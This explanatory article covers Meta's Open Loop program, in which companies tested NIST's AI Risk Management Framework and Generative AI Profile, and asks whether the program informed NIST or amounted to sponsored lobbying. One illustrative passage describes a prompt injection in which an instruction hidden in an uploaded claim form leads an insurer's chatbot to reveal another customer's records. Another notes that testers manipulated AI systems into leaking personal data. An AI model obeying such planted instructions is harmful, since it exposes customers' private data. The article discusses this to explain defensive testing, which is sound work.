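# Meta's Open Loop US program: testing the NIST AI Risk Management Framework on generative AI

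## The NIST framework and Meta's plan to test it, 2020 to 2023

Open Loop is a Meta program in which companies try out rules and guidance for artificial intelligence (AI) and report what works. Its first program in the United States began in November 2023 and tested the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video. The framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. Meta "initiated and supported" the program, according to RWS (2024), a British content company that took part. The consulting firm Accenture was Meta's partner. The program produced two reports in 2024, both summarized in Open Loop's *Generative AI Risk Management*. One covers the risks of AI-made content and the testing of AI systems for flaws. The other covers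 companies' experience with NIST's guidance for generative AI, the Generative AI Profile, which was then still a draft.

### The framework and its four functions

NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023. Congress had called for such a framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as NIST notes in a list of its mandates. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, the later companion volume on generative AI, that the framework is meant to help organizations consider trustworthiness when they design, develop, use and evaluate AI. No company has to adopt it, so its effect depends on whether firms can work out what it means for their own products and find the work worth doing.

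NIST sorted the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose an insurer builds a chatbot on another company's language model to answer customers' questions about their policies. Under "govern", the insurer assigns responsibility by deciding which executive can approve or stop the launch, who reviews complaints, and what the contract must require of the model's supplier. Under "map", its staff write down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. The chatbot might invent coverage a policy does not include, reveal one customer's details to another, or give worse answers in Spanish than in English.

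"Measure" means finding out how often these things happen. Staff can ask the chatbot several hundred questions with known answers and count the errors. They can also try to trick it into revealing private data, which is a simple case of AI red-teaming, the structured adversarial testing of an AI system to find flaws and harmful outputs. "Manage" covers what the insurer does about the results. If the chatbot misstates coverage in 3% of its answers, the insurer could restrict it to quoting the policy, pass disputed claims to a human agent, postpone the launch or drop the product. The framework sets no threshold, so the insurer must decide whether 3% is too many. If the supplier ships a new version of the model after launch, the old error counts no longer hold, and staff have to map and measure again. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM founded in 2023, compares this repetition to a military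 planning cycle in which a pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts.

The insurer in this example is one link in an AI value chain, the series of organizations that build, adapt, deploy and use an AI system. The insurer doesn't know what data its supplier used to build the model, and the supplier may not know what the insurer's customers ask. This division of knowledge changes if the insurer starts from an open model, whose trained weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) anyone can download, run and modify, subject to its license. The insurer can then retrain the model on its own documents, possibly without the original developer ever knowing. It is hard to decide who should do the measuring in that case, and version 1.0 of the framework left much of that question open.

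### What generative AI added, and what the White House ordered

NIST wrote the AI RMF for every kind of AI, but the output of generative models is often harder to check than that of other models. A lender can compare a model's loan scores with what borrowers later repaid. A generative model can return almost any text to almost any request, often with no single correct answer to compare it with, and the same model may write insurance letters at one firm and software at another. By the time NIST finished the Generative AI Profile, it had listed 12 risks for generative AI (NIST, 2024).

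President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, started that work. Section 4.1 instructed NIST to write companions for generative AI to both the AI RMF and its framework for secure software development, and to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, with attention to harmful uses. It also called for guidelines on red-teaming, especially for "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could also be used for dangerous purposes. *Section-by-Section Summary*, a chart of the order by the law firm Brownstein, gives a time limit of 270 days, which put the deadline in late July 2024. NIST's final profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, is dated July 2024. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

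Two further sections gave tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, with NIST doing part of the work. One required a report on synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered) and on ways to label it, detect it and trace its origin. The other required a plan for promoting AI standards abroad.

The request for public comment that NIST (2023) issued that December shows how little of this was settled. NIST asked what should count as an error or an incident, and how duties should be divided among developers, the firms that deploy a system and end users. It asked whether a red team should test the model, the complete system or each deployment, and whether small organizations could afford red-teaming at all. It also asked whether watermarks survive when someone edits the content, and whether synthetic content poses different risks when the model's weights are widely available.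 It listed the value chain as a source of risk in its own right when one developer refines a model that another built.

These questions are partly technical, but several concern what companies do now and what they could afford to do, and NIST could not answer those in its own laboratories. When it announced a consortium for its new AI Safety Institute shortly after the order, NIST wrote that it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders" for these tasks. Any company could submit up to 25 pages of comments by February 2, 2024. Open Loop offered a report from firms that had tried to apply the text, which a written comment usually does not include.

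### Policy prototyping and the European trial of 2020

Open Loop uses policy prototyping, in which organizations apply a real or proposed rule in a structured trial and report where it is unclear or unworkable. The idea comes from product design, where companies show users an early version before committing to a final one. Open Loop's *How we work* describes the stages. The organizers choose a text and identify the requirements that look unclear, infeasible or costly. They assemble a group of policymakers, academics, civil society organizations and companies, and write a test plan and a playbook (a practical guide to compliance). Only the companies apply the text, which they test on their own products, while civil society groups speak for the people the technology affects. The organizers then turn the feedback into recommendations.

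Open Loop ran its first European trial from September to November 2020, when the European Union had no AI law yet, only a white paper from the European Commission. The white paper proposed that regulators or outside auditors check high-risk systems before deployment. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had proposed instead that companies assess the risks of their own automated systems, much as EU data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data, and consult a regulator only about high risks they could not reduce. The trial tested a draft law, complete with articles and recitals, that Open Loop had based on this proposal from its own sponsor. Andrade and Kontschieder (2021) openly acknowledge this in *AI Impact Assessment*, the full report on the trial.

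Ten AI companies joined, all of them startups or young growing firms. Among them were Feedzai, which detects bank fraud, Rogervoice, which turns speech into text so that deaf people can make telephone calls, and Reface, which makes a face-swapping app. Each picked one of its own AI applications. The organizers promised not to ask for confidential information and not to pass judgment on anyone's product. The test itself took four weeks:

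- In week one, the companies read the draft law and explained how they understood its main terms.
- In week two, they carried out a simplified risk assessment with nothing but the legal text to guide them.
- In week three, they commented on how clear and how useful each requirement had been.
- In week four, they received the playbook, with its ten-step procedure, list of values, catalog of harms and examples of remedies, and said what they would now do differently.

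Participants gave feedback in workshops at the start and end, and through weekly surveys in a smartphone app, which they could answer in text, audio, video or diagrams. The organizers judged the draft by whether companies understood it, whether it led them to find and reduce risks, and what it cost them.

The companies said the draft law was clear, but only half were confident that they could do what it required. All of them identified some risks, but mostly technical ones such as biased training data or poor accuracy. They mentioned effects on people's autonomy or on society much less often. Most companies never judged how serious each risk was, and many could not tell whether their remedies would be enough. After reading the playbook, all the participants said they would change their assessments. Rogervoice, for example, noticed that it had little voice data for some accents and age groups,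 so its service might work worse for those callers. The most common estimate of the time needed for a full assessment was 5 to 50 hours.

Based on this, Andrade and Kontschieder recommended that lawmakers publish practical guidance together with a law, define the risks they have in mind, and make companies explain why a remedy is adequate. The evidence for these recommendations is direct but thin. Ten companies took part, but Reface and the translation company Unbabel did so only in the first week. The published shares of companies that had completed each playbook step unprompted are all multiples of 20%, which would fit answers from five companies. Andrade and Kontschieder list the small sample, the short time, the lack of any enforcement and the absence of larger firms as limits.

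Their leading recommendation was that lawmakers prescribe a procedure for assessing risk rather than a fixed list of high-risk sectors and uses, because a procedure "will do a better job" of fitting requirements to context. The trial could not show that, because no company tried the Commission's approach for comparison. The recommendation also matches the position Facebook had taken before the trial began. Facebook's *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021) nevertheless presented the results as support for a "more flexible, practicable, and innovative method" than prescriptive rules.

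The draft law divided everyone involved into developers, users, end-users and subjects (the people a decision affects). In 2020, Allegro.ai, which sells software that other firms use to build their models, could not place itself in any of these groups. It neither built nor deployed decision-making systems, but its customers used its tools to do both. Andrade and Kontschieder concluded that the value chain was more complex than the draft allowed for, which made it hard to say who should assess a risk and who should reduce it. Firms in the US program raised the same problem with NIST four years later.

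### The American launch

By 2023 Open Loop had run programs on several continents and had moved toward testing texts written by governments. In Singapore it worked with regulators and 12 companies on guidance based on the country's existing AI governance framework. *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (Andrade and Zarra, 2023) describes a European trial in which more than 50 companies tested parts of the proposed AI Act. The US program followed this pattern. NIST, not Meta, wrote the text being tested, which removes one objection to the 2020 trial. Meta still chose which text to test and which topics to stress, and it was not a neutral party. It releases its own open models, and Open Loop's *Program Overview* lists the US program under "Open Source AI" as well as "Risk Management". In March 2024 Meta (2024) was also urging another Commerce Department agency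 to work with NIST on standard evaluations along the value chain.

The program launched within weeks of the executive order. Open Loop named Accenture as its partner but did not say which tasks the firm took on. In the European trial, the consulting firm Considerati had helped with the method, content and analysis. Open Loop said it would also draw on experts from NIST, international organizations, civil society and universities. LGBT Tech joined the panel of experts, as Ithier (2024) announced in *LGBT Tech's Role in the Open Loop US Program*.

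Open Loop's overall aim was to check that the AI RMF was "clear, implementable and effective" for companies dealing with the risks of generative AI. It set three goals. First, companies would apply the framework and comment on it so that NIST could improve later versions. Second, the program would collect good practices and point out gaps in the guidance. Third, it would bring companies, experts and policymakers together to exchange solutions. The first two goals amount to a usability test, and the 2020 measures (understanding, effect and cost) would suit them well. The third is harder to test because a program can meet it just by holding meetings.

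Forty companies took part in the first phase, including AI startups, firms that sell AI risk and assurance services, and established multinationals. The group was broader than the ten young firms of 2020. Open Loop says the individuals ranged from senior decision-makers to safety, compliance and product development staff. The inclusion of assurance firms matters when interpreting the results because they earn money when other companies need help with risk management.

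Open Loop promised participants a chance to learn how the framework applies to generative AI, join workshops with peers and policy experts, and present their own approach to AI governance. It also promised them a voice in future versions of the AI RMF and the chance to "influence future approaches to (international) AI policy beyond the United States". When RWS announced its participation in April 2024, its head of global privacy, Christel Cao-Delebarre, spoke of "influencing future policy" and of improving the company's own AI practice. The workshops, which RWS expected to run until September 2024, were confidential. This probably made it easier for companies to admit where they struggled with the framework, but it left outsiders dependent on Open Loop's reports for what the companies had said.

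## The two rounds of company testing in 2024

### Forty companies and an expert group

The first round ran from January to April 2024 and covered AI red-teaming and synthetic content. Open Loop chose these topics partly because they were "of particular interest for NIST". NIST's public working group on generative AI had a similar focus. According to the final profile, the group limited itself to governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (where content came from and how people have altered it).

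The 40 companies in the first round had only NIST's general framework of January 2023 to apply, because NIST did not post its draft profile on generative AI for comment until April 29, 2024. Open Loop could therefore use the first round to collect existing practices and ask whether the general framework helped, but not to test instructions written for generative AI.

Will Sweeney, the founder of Zaviant, a data security and privacy consultancy in Philadelphia, described his firm's part in the work to a reporter in early 2024. Zaviant began as an observer and became a "supporting company" at the end of 2023, according to Technical.ly's *This Philly firm is helping shape federal AI policy*. Sweeney said the firm attended meetings every two weeks to discuss concerns about AI and ways to reduce the risks. He listed red-teaming, the origin of data, bias, and how to notice that an algorithm isn't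 doing its job as topics. Zaviant was also using what it learned to advise clients, for example to test AI systems regularly for flaws.

Sweeney describes a discussion group more than a trial. Open Loop's outline of the American program mentions "collaborative discussions and deep dive workshops", but no surveys and nothing like the risk assessments that companies carried out in the 2020 European trial. Zaviant advised on other firms' systems, so its experience may not have been typical.

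A separate expert group worked alongside the companies. Ithier writes that the group, which included LGBT Tech, examined how companies were managing AI risk, where they struggled, and how the NIST framework could help. Such a group can point out harms that a company's own staff might miss, like a content filter that blocks harmless posts by gay users. Ithier does not say which recommendations came from the experts.

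The first report was public by June 21, 2024. Open Loop's summary of it gives the topics, the dates and the number of companies, but no findings or recommendations, so it doesn't show how many of the 40 companies red-teamed their products or labeled their output. Even a full count would rely on self-reporting by an unusual group. The companies had volunteered to spend months discussing a voluntary framework, so they probably cared more about AI risk than most firms do.

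### What counts as red-teaming

Other work from the same period shows why companies found the two topics hard, though it can't replace the answers of Open Loop's participants. The first difficulty with red-teaming is how broadly the term is defined. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), written by the organizers of a February workshop, repeats the executive order's definition, under which the testing often takes place in a controlled setting and together with the system's developers. That definition arguably covers both two employees who spend an afternoon trying to make a chatbot insult them and a dozen outside specialists who spend two months checking whether the same model helps with cyberattacks.

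*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) compares earlier red-teaming methods and practices and finds that they differ in what they test, who does the testing and with what resources, and which decisions follow. Their purpose is often vague. The study accepts red-teaming as a useful umbrella term, but warns that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the research group IAPS asked NIST for guidance that defines and distinguishes the types of red-teaming, because practitioners use the word for many different techniques. Until companies share such definitions, a survey in which they say that they red-team is weak evidence of how thoroughly they test.

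What a red team tests also affects what it can find. Suppose an insurer's chatbot reads documents that customers upload. A red team that tests only the underlying language model can ask it to write a fraudulent email. But the team can't discover that an attacker could hide an instruction in an uploaded claim form to make the chatbot reveal another customer's records. That flaw appears only when the model, the documents and the customer database are connected.

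Companies also have to decide who should do the work. Their own staff know where the system is weak but may want the launch to go ahead, while outsiders are more independent but need access and cost money. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* describes red-teaming as work with experts in the relevant field, and includes ordinary requests that lead to harmful answers as well as deliberate attacks. A pharmacist might immediately spot a fluent but dangerous answer about drug doses that a software engineer would miss. Software can produce thousands of test questions cheaply, but OpenAI notes that these assessments often benefit from human review. A large developer can pay for this more easily than a startup with ten employees.

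A red team that finds five flaws can't tell how many remain. If it finds none, the system may be safe or the testers may have been unskilled. Red-teaming reduces risk only if someone then fixes the flaws, restricts the product or cancels the launch. A company that reports only that it "does red-teaming" therefore leaves out what matters most to its customers, which is how it acted on the results.

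### What a label or watermark can show

Companies can mark synthetic content with several techniques, each of which gives a different kind of evidence. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) quote an action from the draft that lists digital watermarks, metadata, cryptographic hash functions and blockchain technology. They warn that these tools may need further development before companies can use them, whereas a company can set up a feedback form immediately.

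Metadata is information stored with a file, such as the name of the program that made an image. It is easy to add but also easily lost, since a screenshot does not carry it over. A watermark is in the content itself. An image generator can change pixels by amounts too small to see, and a text generator can favor certain words in a pattern that a detector can find by counting them. Watermarks survive simple copying, but heavy editing or rewriting can destroy them. A short text may also contain too few words to detect the pattern.

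A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. A company can store the hashes of everything its model produces and later check whether a file is an exact copy. If someone changes a single pixel, the hash no longer matches. Storing these records on a blockchain can make later tampering evident, but it can't establish that the original record was true.

A detected watermark is fairly good evidence that a particular tool produced the content. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person did, because some tools don't add watermarks and someone may have removed it. A watermark also doesn't show whether the content is accurate. An AI label would appear on a correct flood warning written by AI but not on a false one written by a person. The privacy group EPIC warned NIST that the current limits of labels and watermarks undermine them as a safeguard unless companies also take other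 measures.

Companies also need a rule for which uses of AI require a label before they can apply any of these techniques consistently, and technical standards alone don't provide one. If an advertising agency uses AI to remove a lamppost from a photograph, a label on the whole picture may mislead viewers into thinking the scene is invented. If the agency labels only entirely synthetic pictures, a real photograph in which AI has changed a politician's gesture would go unlabeled.

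### What the draft profile asked of companies

In the second round, companies received a more specific text, the draft Generative AI Profile. It was one of four drafts announced in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*. In *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, the law firm Hogan Lovells counts more than 400 possible actions for managing the draft's 12 risks.

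NIST asked commenters whether it should group the risks. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), part of the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, sorted them by source in its *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2024). Murray and colleagues, affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, offered several groupings, including one that follows the life of a model from design to widespread use. The table compares that grouping with CIPL's.

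| Risk in the draft | What it covers | Source, according to CIPL | Stage, according to Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Human misuse | Deployment and use |
| Confabulation | False content in a confident tone | Model | Deployment and use |
| Dangerous or violent recommendations | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime | Model | Deployment and use |
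| Data privacy | Leaks of health, location or other sensitive data | Model | Design, training and testing |
| Environmental | Heavy use of resources in training | Society | Design, training and testing |
| Human-AI configuration | Overreliance, emotional attachment, deceptive behavior by a system | Human misuse | Longer-term spread |
| Information integrity | Unchecked content and large disinformation campaigns | Society | Longer-term spread |
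| Information security | Help with hacking, and attacks on the AI system itself | Society | Deployment and use |
| Intellectual property | Infringing copies, exposure of trade secrets | Society | Design, training and testing |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse images, sexual images of adults without their consent | Human misuse | Deployment and use |
| Toxicity, bias and homogenization | Hate speech, stereotypes, worse results for some groups or languages | Society | Longer-term spread |
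| Value chain and component integration | Parts and data from suppliers that nobody can trace or has checked | Model | Design, training and testing |

The two groupings lead to different ideas of who should act. CIPL puts "human-AI configuration" under misuse by humans, which suggests oversight by the firm that deploys the system. But a customer who trusts a chatbot too much isn't necessarily misusing it, and the developer may have trained it to sound certain. Murray and colleagues consider the category too broad to manage as one risk. They also argue that the value chain isn't a separate harm, because badly checked data from a supplier worsens other risks on the list, such as privacy leaks or bias.

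The draft grouped its suggested actions under the framework's four functions and gave each action a code. Under "manage", it suggested that companies give users a simple way to report problems, such as a form or hotline (MG-4.1-004). Under "govern", it suggested minimum thresholds for deciding whether to launch (GV-4.3-003). Under "measure", it suggested red-teaming and similar exercises to find unforeseen failures (MS-1.1-003). A startup could set up a hotline in a day, but to set a launch threshold it must decide how much risk it will accept. Murray and colleagues note that many developers had not yet decided this.

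NIST had marked some groups of actions as "foundational". This helped little because, as Murray and colleagues point out, the label still covered several hundred actions. They proposed marking individual actions as core or non-core, and sorting them by how mature the company and the technology need to be. CIPL wanted NIST to merge actions because the long list could burden small firms and repeated topics such as provenance under several functions. Spending only one hour on each of 400 actions would take a company ten 40-hour weeks, far more than the most common estimate for a full risk assessment in the European trial. Firms can choose which actions to take, but they have to understand the list first.

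### What the companies asked of NIST

Open Loop published its second US report in November 2024, after NIST finalized the profile in July. The report covers companies that had analyzed the draft and "started to operationalize" it. Open Loop gives no separate participant count for this round. In NIST's *Speaker Biographies* (2024), the entry for Taja Naidoo, who led work on Open Loop at Meta, mentions a group of 40 companies that explored both the framework and the profile. It is unclear how many stayed to the end or how far any of them got in putting the draft into practice.

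According to Open Loop, the companies wanted NIST to do more to define the AI value chain by its actors, roles and responsibilities. They also wanted it to do more to ensure that international standards and requirements are flexible, so that companies can make decisions based on the context in which they use generative AI. Open Loop gives these as examples, so the report presumably contains more requests.

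The request for defined roles is the easier of the two to support. A firm reading a list of 400 actions has to know which are its own job and which are its supplier's. CIPL had made a similar request in May, asking NIST to separate the profile's actions for developers of foundation models from those for downstream developers. Since both raised the problem, it is more likely that the text was unclear and less likely that Open Loop's participants had misread it. Their agreement doesn't settle how to divide the actions. Model developers and the firms that use their models each have a reason to leave more of the work to the other.

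Flexible standards are harder to judge without details. A tool that suggests headlines and one that summarizes medical records shouldn't need the same tests, and a rigid rule could require too much testing of the first or too little of the second. But flexibility lets a company choose the tests it expects to pass, which makes it harder for customers to compare it with a competitor. The two requests also partly conflict, because a standard that assigns a duty to the deployer removes some of the deployer's discretion, even if it leaves open how to carry the duty out. Much depends on which duties the companies wanted to fix and which they wanted to leave to each firm, and Open Loop's summary doesn't cover this.

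The companies' opinions are good evidence about whether the guidance is clear. If a company's compliance staff can't tell whether an action applies to them, the guidance is unclear to at least some of its intended users. The opinions are much weaker evidence about safety, because Open Loop describes no comparison group and no measurement of harmful outputs before and after companies used the draft. A company might find the profile clear and still release a chatbot that leaks private data, or it might complain about an action that would have prevented the leak.

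A stronger test would give the draft profile to some companies and only the general framework to similar ones, then have the same outside testers attack both groups' products. NIST was involved in a more practical exercise, though apparently without the comparison. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes this unpublished study, in which testers manipulated AI systems into disclosing personal data or giving guidance for cyberattacks. The testers reportedly found some categories in the NIST framework too vague to be useful in practice. The companies had also wanted clearer guidance, but the testers' finding came from trying to use the categories on real flaws.

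### An illustration with an open model

Open Loop mentions no findings about open models in either summary, despite the program's "Open Source AI" label. Yet the question of roles is hardest for open models. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry and civil society, notes that providers of closed models can more directly monitor and moderate how people use them. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of that control.

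The following illustration doesn't come from the program. An insurer downloads an open model, retrains it on its own policy documents and runs it on its own servers as a customer chatbot. The developer has no contract with the insurer and doesn't know that the chatbot exists. Responsibility for three of the draft's actions might then fall as follows.

The insurer, as deployer, is responsible for the reporting channel (MG-4.1-004) because its customers see the wrong answers and may not know which company made the original model. The developer could open a channel for firms that download its models, so the insurer can report defects it can't fix itself.

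The developer should do the first adversarial testing (MS-1.1-003), looking for dangerous abilities before it publishes the weights, because it can't recall the copies afterward. The insurer can't rely on those results, because retraining may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and the developer never tested the chatbot with the insurer's customer data. The insurer therefore has to test the finished system, and since it has changed the model, one could reasonably call it a developer too.

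In practice, the insurer has to be responsible for marking the output (MG-4.1-008). The developer can include watermarking software with the model, but the insurer runs the software that generates the answers and can often switch the watermark off. A malicious user who downloads the same model can switch it off just as easily, and assigning roles in voluntary guidance won't prevent that.

If the insurer paid for access to a closed model instead, the supplier could add the watermark on its own servers, watch for misuse and correct a flaw for all its customers at once. With the downloaded model, the developer can only publish a corrected version, and the insurer has to notice it, install it and retest the chatbot.

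## What reached NIST, and whether the program was policy influence, 2024 to 2026

The companies wanted NIST to settle questions, like the insurer's, about which firm in the chain should do what. Their views could change the Generative AI Profile only if NIST received them before it finished writing the document.

### The order of events

In December 2023, NIST asked the public for general information, and it later wrote in the Federal Register that the answers had informed the draft profile (NIST, 2024). It then asked for public comments on the draft itself.

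| Date | NIST | Open Loop, Meta and Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Collects answers to its first request | First round begins |
| February 2 | First comments due | Meta and Accenture file separate comments |
| April 29 | Posts the draft profile | First round ends during the month |
| May 31 | Collects comments on the draft | Meta files comments on the draft |
| June 2 | Comments on the draft due | |
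| June 21 | Works on the final version | First report public by this date |
| July 26 | Publishes the final profile | |
| November | | Second report |

The second report came out almost four months after the final profile, so it can't have changed the profile. The first report almost certainly came too late for the April draft, because it covers a round that lasted until April. It was public at least five weeks before NIST finished the final version, so it could have affected that version. NIST had warned that it might not consider comments that arrived after June 2, but it listed one that the trade group USTelecom sent on June 26.

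The companies' views could also have reached NIST before Open Loop published anything. Open Loop said NIST experts were among its collaborators, but did not name them or say which meetings they attended. If a NIST employee heard a company explain in March why it couldn't apply part of the framework, the employee could have told the drafters the next day, and the public would not know. The second round may also have begun before July, which would have given its participants a few weeks to be heard.

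NIST lists no written submissions from Open Loop, either in response to its first request or on the draft profile. The more than 240 responses to the first request include those from Meta and Accenture, but the program's first round was only about a month old by then, so neither company could have reported much from it. The list of about 80 submissions on the draft profile includes Meta's but none from Accenture. Meta filed after the first round had ended, so it could have passed on what the 40 companies had said.

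### From the draft to the final profile

When NIST announced the draft profile in April, it counted more than 400 suggested actions. The final version, announced in July, has just over 200, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. CIPL had asked NIST to merge actions, and Murray and colleagues had asked it to set priorities among them, so NIST had public reasons to cut the list regardless of what it heard from Open Loop. NIST also announced 13 risks in April and 12 in July, but it probably didn't drop one, because Hogan Lovells and several commenters counted only 12 in the draft.

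NIST redefined some of the risks. It moved hate speech out of the bias category and into the one for dangerous and violent content. It also removed deceptive behavior by a system from its definition of "human-AI configuration," which now focuses on people who trust AI too much, distrust it without good reason, or become emotionally attached to it. Murray and colleagues had complained that this category was too broad.

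Another change shows how hard it is to trace influence on the profile. CIPL had sorted the risks by whether they came from the model, human misuse or society. In the final profile, NIST kept a plain list but suggested a grouping in a footnote, under almost the same three headings. Eight of the 12 risks are in the same group in both versions, and NIST put a ninth, data privacy, in all three groups. The match suggests CIPL's influence but doesn't establish it, because NIST says it took the grouping partly from a British government-backed scientific report on AI safety, which CIPL may have read too. The general resemblance between the profile and Open Loop's requests is even weaker evidence of influence.

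NIST influenced Open Loop's choice of red-teaming as a topic. The executive order had already given NIST the task, and the December request asked about both red-teaming and synthetic content, as ITPro's *Biden Administration seeks industry views on AI safety guidelines* reported before the first round began. The draft then included red-teaming guidelines in an action (MS-2.7-016) that Hugging Face (2024), a platform for sharing AI models, singled out for praise. The software trade group BSA (2024) wanted NIST to adapt its red-teaming advice to specific circumstances. Carnegie Mellon University had held its February workshop to support the same NIST work. Open Loop's companies may have added useful detail, but NIST would have covered red-teaming without them.

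An effect is more plausible on synthetic content, because NIST covered much of it in a separate document, NIST AI 100-4, which describes methods for labeling, authenticating and detecting AI-made content. NIST released a draft alongside the profile in April but did not finish it with the profile in July, so the first Open Loop report had more time to reach its drafters. Others also commented on the draft, including BSA, which asked NIST to support research on making watermarks and metadata harder to remove.

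NIST kept the value chain as a separate risk, although Murray and colleagues had argued that it only makes other risks worse. NIST explains in the final profile that generative AI aggravates this risk because the training data may be too large for people to check and because many products reuse a small number of models. The companies in Open Loop's second round wanted more than a description of the problem, but they had studied the draft, so their request doesn't show whether the final version met any of their concerns.

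NIST treats the availability of a model's weights as one of several characteristics that affect risk, and it allows organizations to adapt their measurements accordingly. It also says that security includes keeping model weights confidential "when applicable", which accommodates developers who publish them. Meta had reason to welcome both passages, but so did Hugging Face and every other company that depends on open models.

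### A better-timed case

NIST moved most clearly toward what the companies wanted in another document, NIST AI 800-1, its guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. It released the first draft on the same day as the final profile. The trade group SIIA (2024) objected that NIST had written the draft only for model developers, whereas the profile had considered the whole life of an AI system. SIIA wanted guidance for the entire value chain, particularly for open models, where the firms that deploy and use a model share responsibility for its risks.

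A second draft was out by March 2025. The digital rights group CDT (2025) welcomed its "clear, actionable recommendations for other actors in the AI value chain", although developers remained the main audience. Open Loop had asked for this kind of clarity in its second report, published between the two drafts.

Too many others had asked for the same change to credit it to Open Loop, although the timing fits. CDT had raised it in its comments on the first draft. The AI Alliance had asked NIST to include the roles of the many actors in the value chain and to make recommendations that developers could "flexibly" implement, which is close to the two requests that Open Loop later reported from its companies. BSA had asked NIST in May to match the profile's practices to each organization's role. NIST could easily have made the change without Open Loop. At most, the program may have strengthened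 an argument that several groups were already making to NIST.

### What Meta had at stake

Meta explained its interest in open-model policy in a March 2024 filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that was studying such models. Meta argued that limits on open releases by American companies would give other countries the lead in AI. It wrote that officials should focus on the responsible deployment of all models "rather than focusing on whether the model weights ...". It also argued that outside researchers find flaws in open models that a closed developer's own staff might miss.

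The division of duties between developers and the firms that run their models matters a great deal to Meta because it publishes the weights of its Llama 2 model. If NIST advised every developer to monitor how customers use its models, a company that runs a closed model on its own servers could do so. Meta couldn't monitor copies of Llama 2 on other firms' computers, so the advice would in effect be advice against publishing the weights. If NIST assigned the monitoring to whichever firm runs the model, Meta could keep publishing weights and its customers would do more of the work.

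Meta has interests as both a developer and a deployer, because it also deploys its models to users of WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, where it would bear a deployer's duties itself. A startup that builds its product on Llama 2, however, might well want Meta to do more of the testing. Open Loop's summary doesn't mention whether any participant disagreed with Meta on this.

NIST's guidance could have significant consequences even though it is voluntary. In the same filing, Meta called for federal AI legislation informed by NIST's work on common standards. If Congress passed such a law, definitions from a voluntary profile could determine who has a legal duty. Shaping the wording early would then be far easier for a company than fighting over it later.

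Other supporters of open models asked NIST for different things. Hugging Face, itself a developer of open models, was willing to accept demanding duties. It wanted developers to have to state the intended scope and capabilities of their models and report any departure from them as a flaw, which would mean more work for developers like Meta. Mozilla (2024), commenting on the first misuse draft, shared Meta's concern that guidance might not fit open models. It argued that NIST had assumed a company controls its model centrally, which made the guidance a poor fit for open, collaborative projects and a heavy burden for all but a few very large AI companies.

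Meta also told the agency that not every model should be released. It had restricted access to its audio generator, Audiobox, partly because people might use it to impersonate others. It added that a company may not want to give away a model that was expensive to train. Meta's argument that it has no way to monitor use does not apply to the models it keeps closed.

### The same question in Europe

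Open Loop had already raised the question of roles in Europe. In April 2023 it published a report that it describes as "proposing an alternative" to the types of actor in the proposed EU AI Act, such as provider, user and importer. The definitions mattered more in Europe, because under a binding law a company's category determines its legal obligations. In its summary of the American program, Open Loop proposes no definitions of its own.

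Counting the 2020 trial, in which Allegro.ai couldn't find its place in the draft law, three Open Loop programs have produced the same complaint. One explanation is that AI companies really are hard to sort into a few types. Similar requests from CIPL, BSA and SIIA support this, and so does the origin of the 2020 categories, which came from Open Loop's own draft and not from a regulator. The other explanation is that Meta keeps returning to the question because it cares how lawmakers answer it. Both are probably true. The companies' confusion can be real even if Meta had its own reasons for asking about it, but those reasons become important once Open Loop recommends new categories as well as reporting the confusion.

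### Useful evidence or sponsored lobbying

Open Loop was, by its own description, an effort to influence policy. It aims to provide "evidence-based input" that can improve existing frameworks or inform lawmaking, and it offered American participants influence as a benefit of joining. Whether this kind of influence helped or misled NIST remains in dispute.

The case for the program is that NIST needed to hear from companies that don't normally write to it. Two participants, RWS and Zaviant, and one member of the expert group, LGBT Tech, don't appear on either of NIST's lists of comments. These are only three organizations, and any of them may have reached NIST through a trade association or NIST's public working group. Still, they suggest that Open Loop gathered opinions beyond those of the large technology companies and law firms that routinely comment.

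Confidentiality may have helped too. NIST publishes the comments it receives, and when it asked for comments on the drafts, it said it would not accept any submitted with a request for confidential treatment. A bank whose chatbot had revealed account numbers would probably not describe the incident in a public comment, but it might in a closed workshop. Open Loop could then pass on the lesson without naming the bank.

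But confidentiality also meant that Meta's critics couldn't check Open Loop's report against what participants said in the workshops, whereas they can read and reply to comments Meta files under its own name. If several participants had complained that developers of open models provide too little documentation, outsiders couldn't have told whether the report gave that complaint its proper weight. NIST also received similar requests from Meta's program and from the AI Alliance, which Meta helped found. An official who treated these as independent would overestimate how widely the industry agreed.

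Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee, doesn't describe this case very well. NIST doesn't regulate Meta, companies are free to ignore the framework, and one program could not easily dominate a process with hundreds of comments and a working group of more than 2,500 members.

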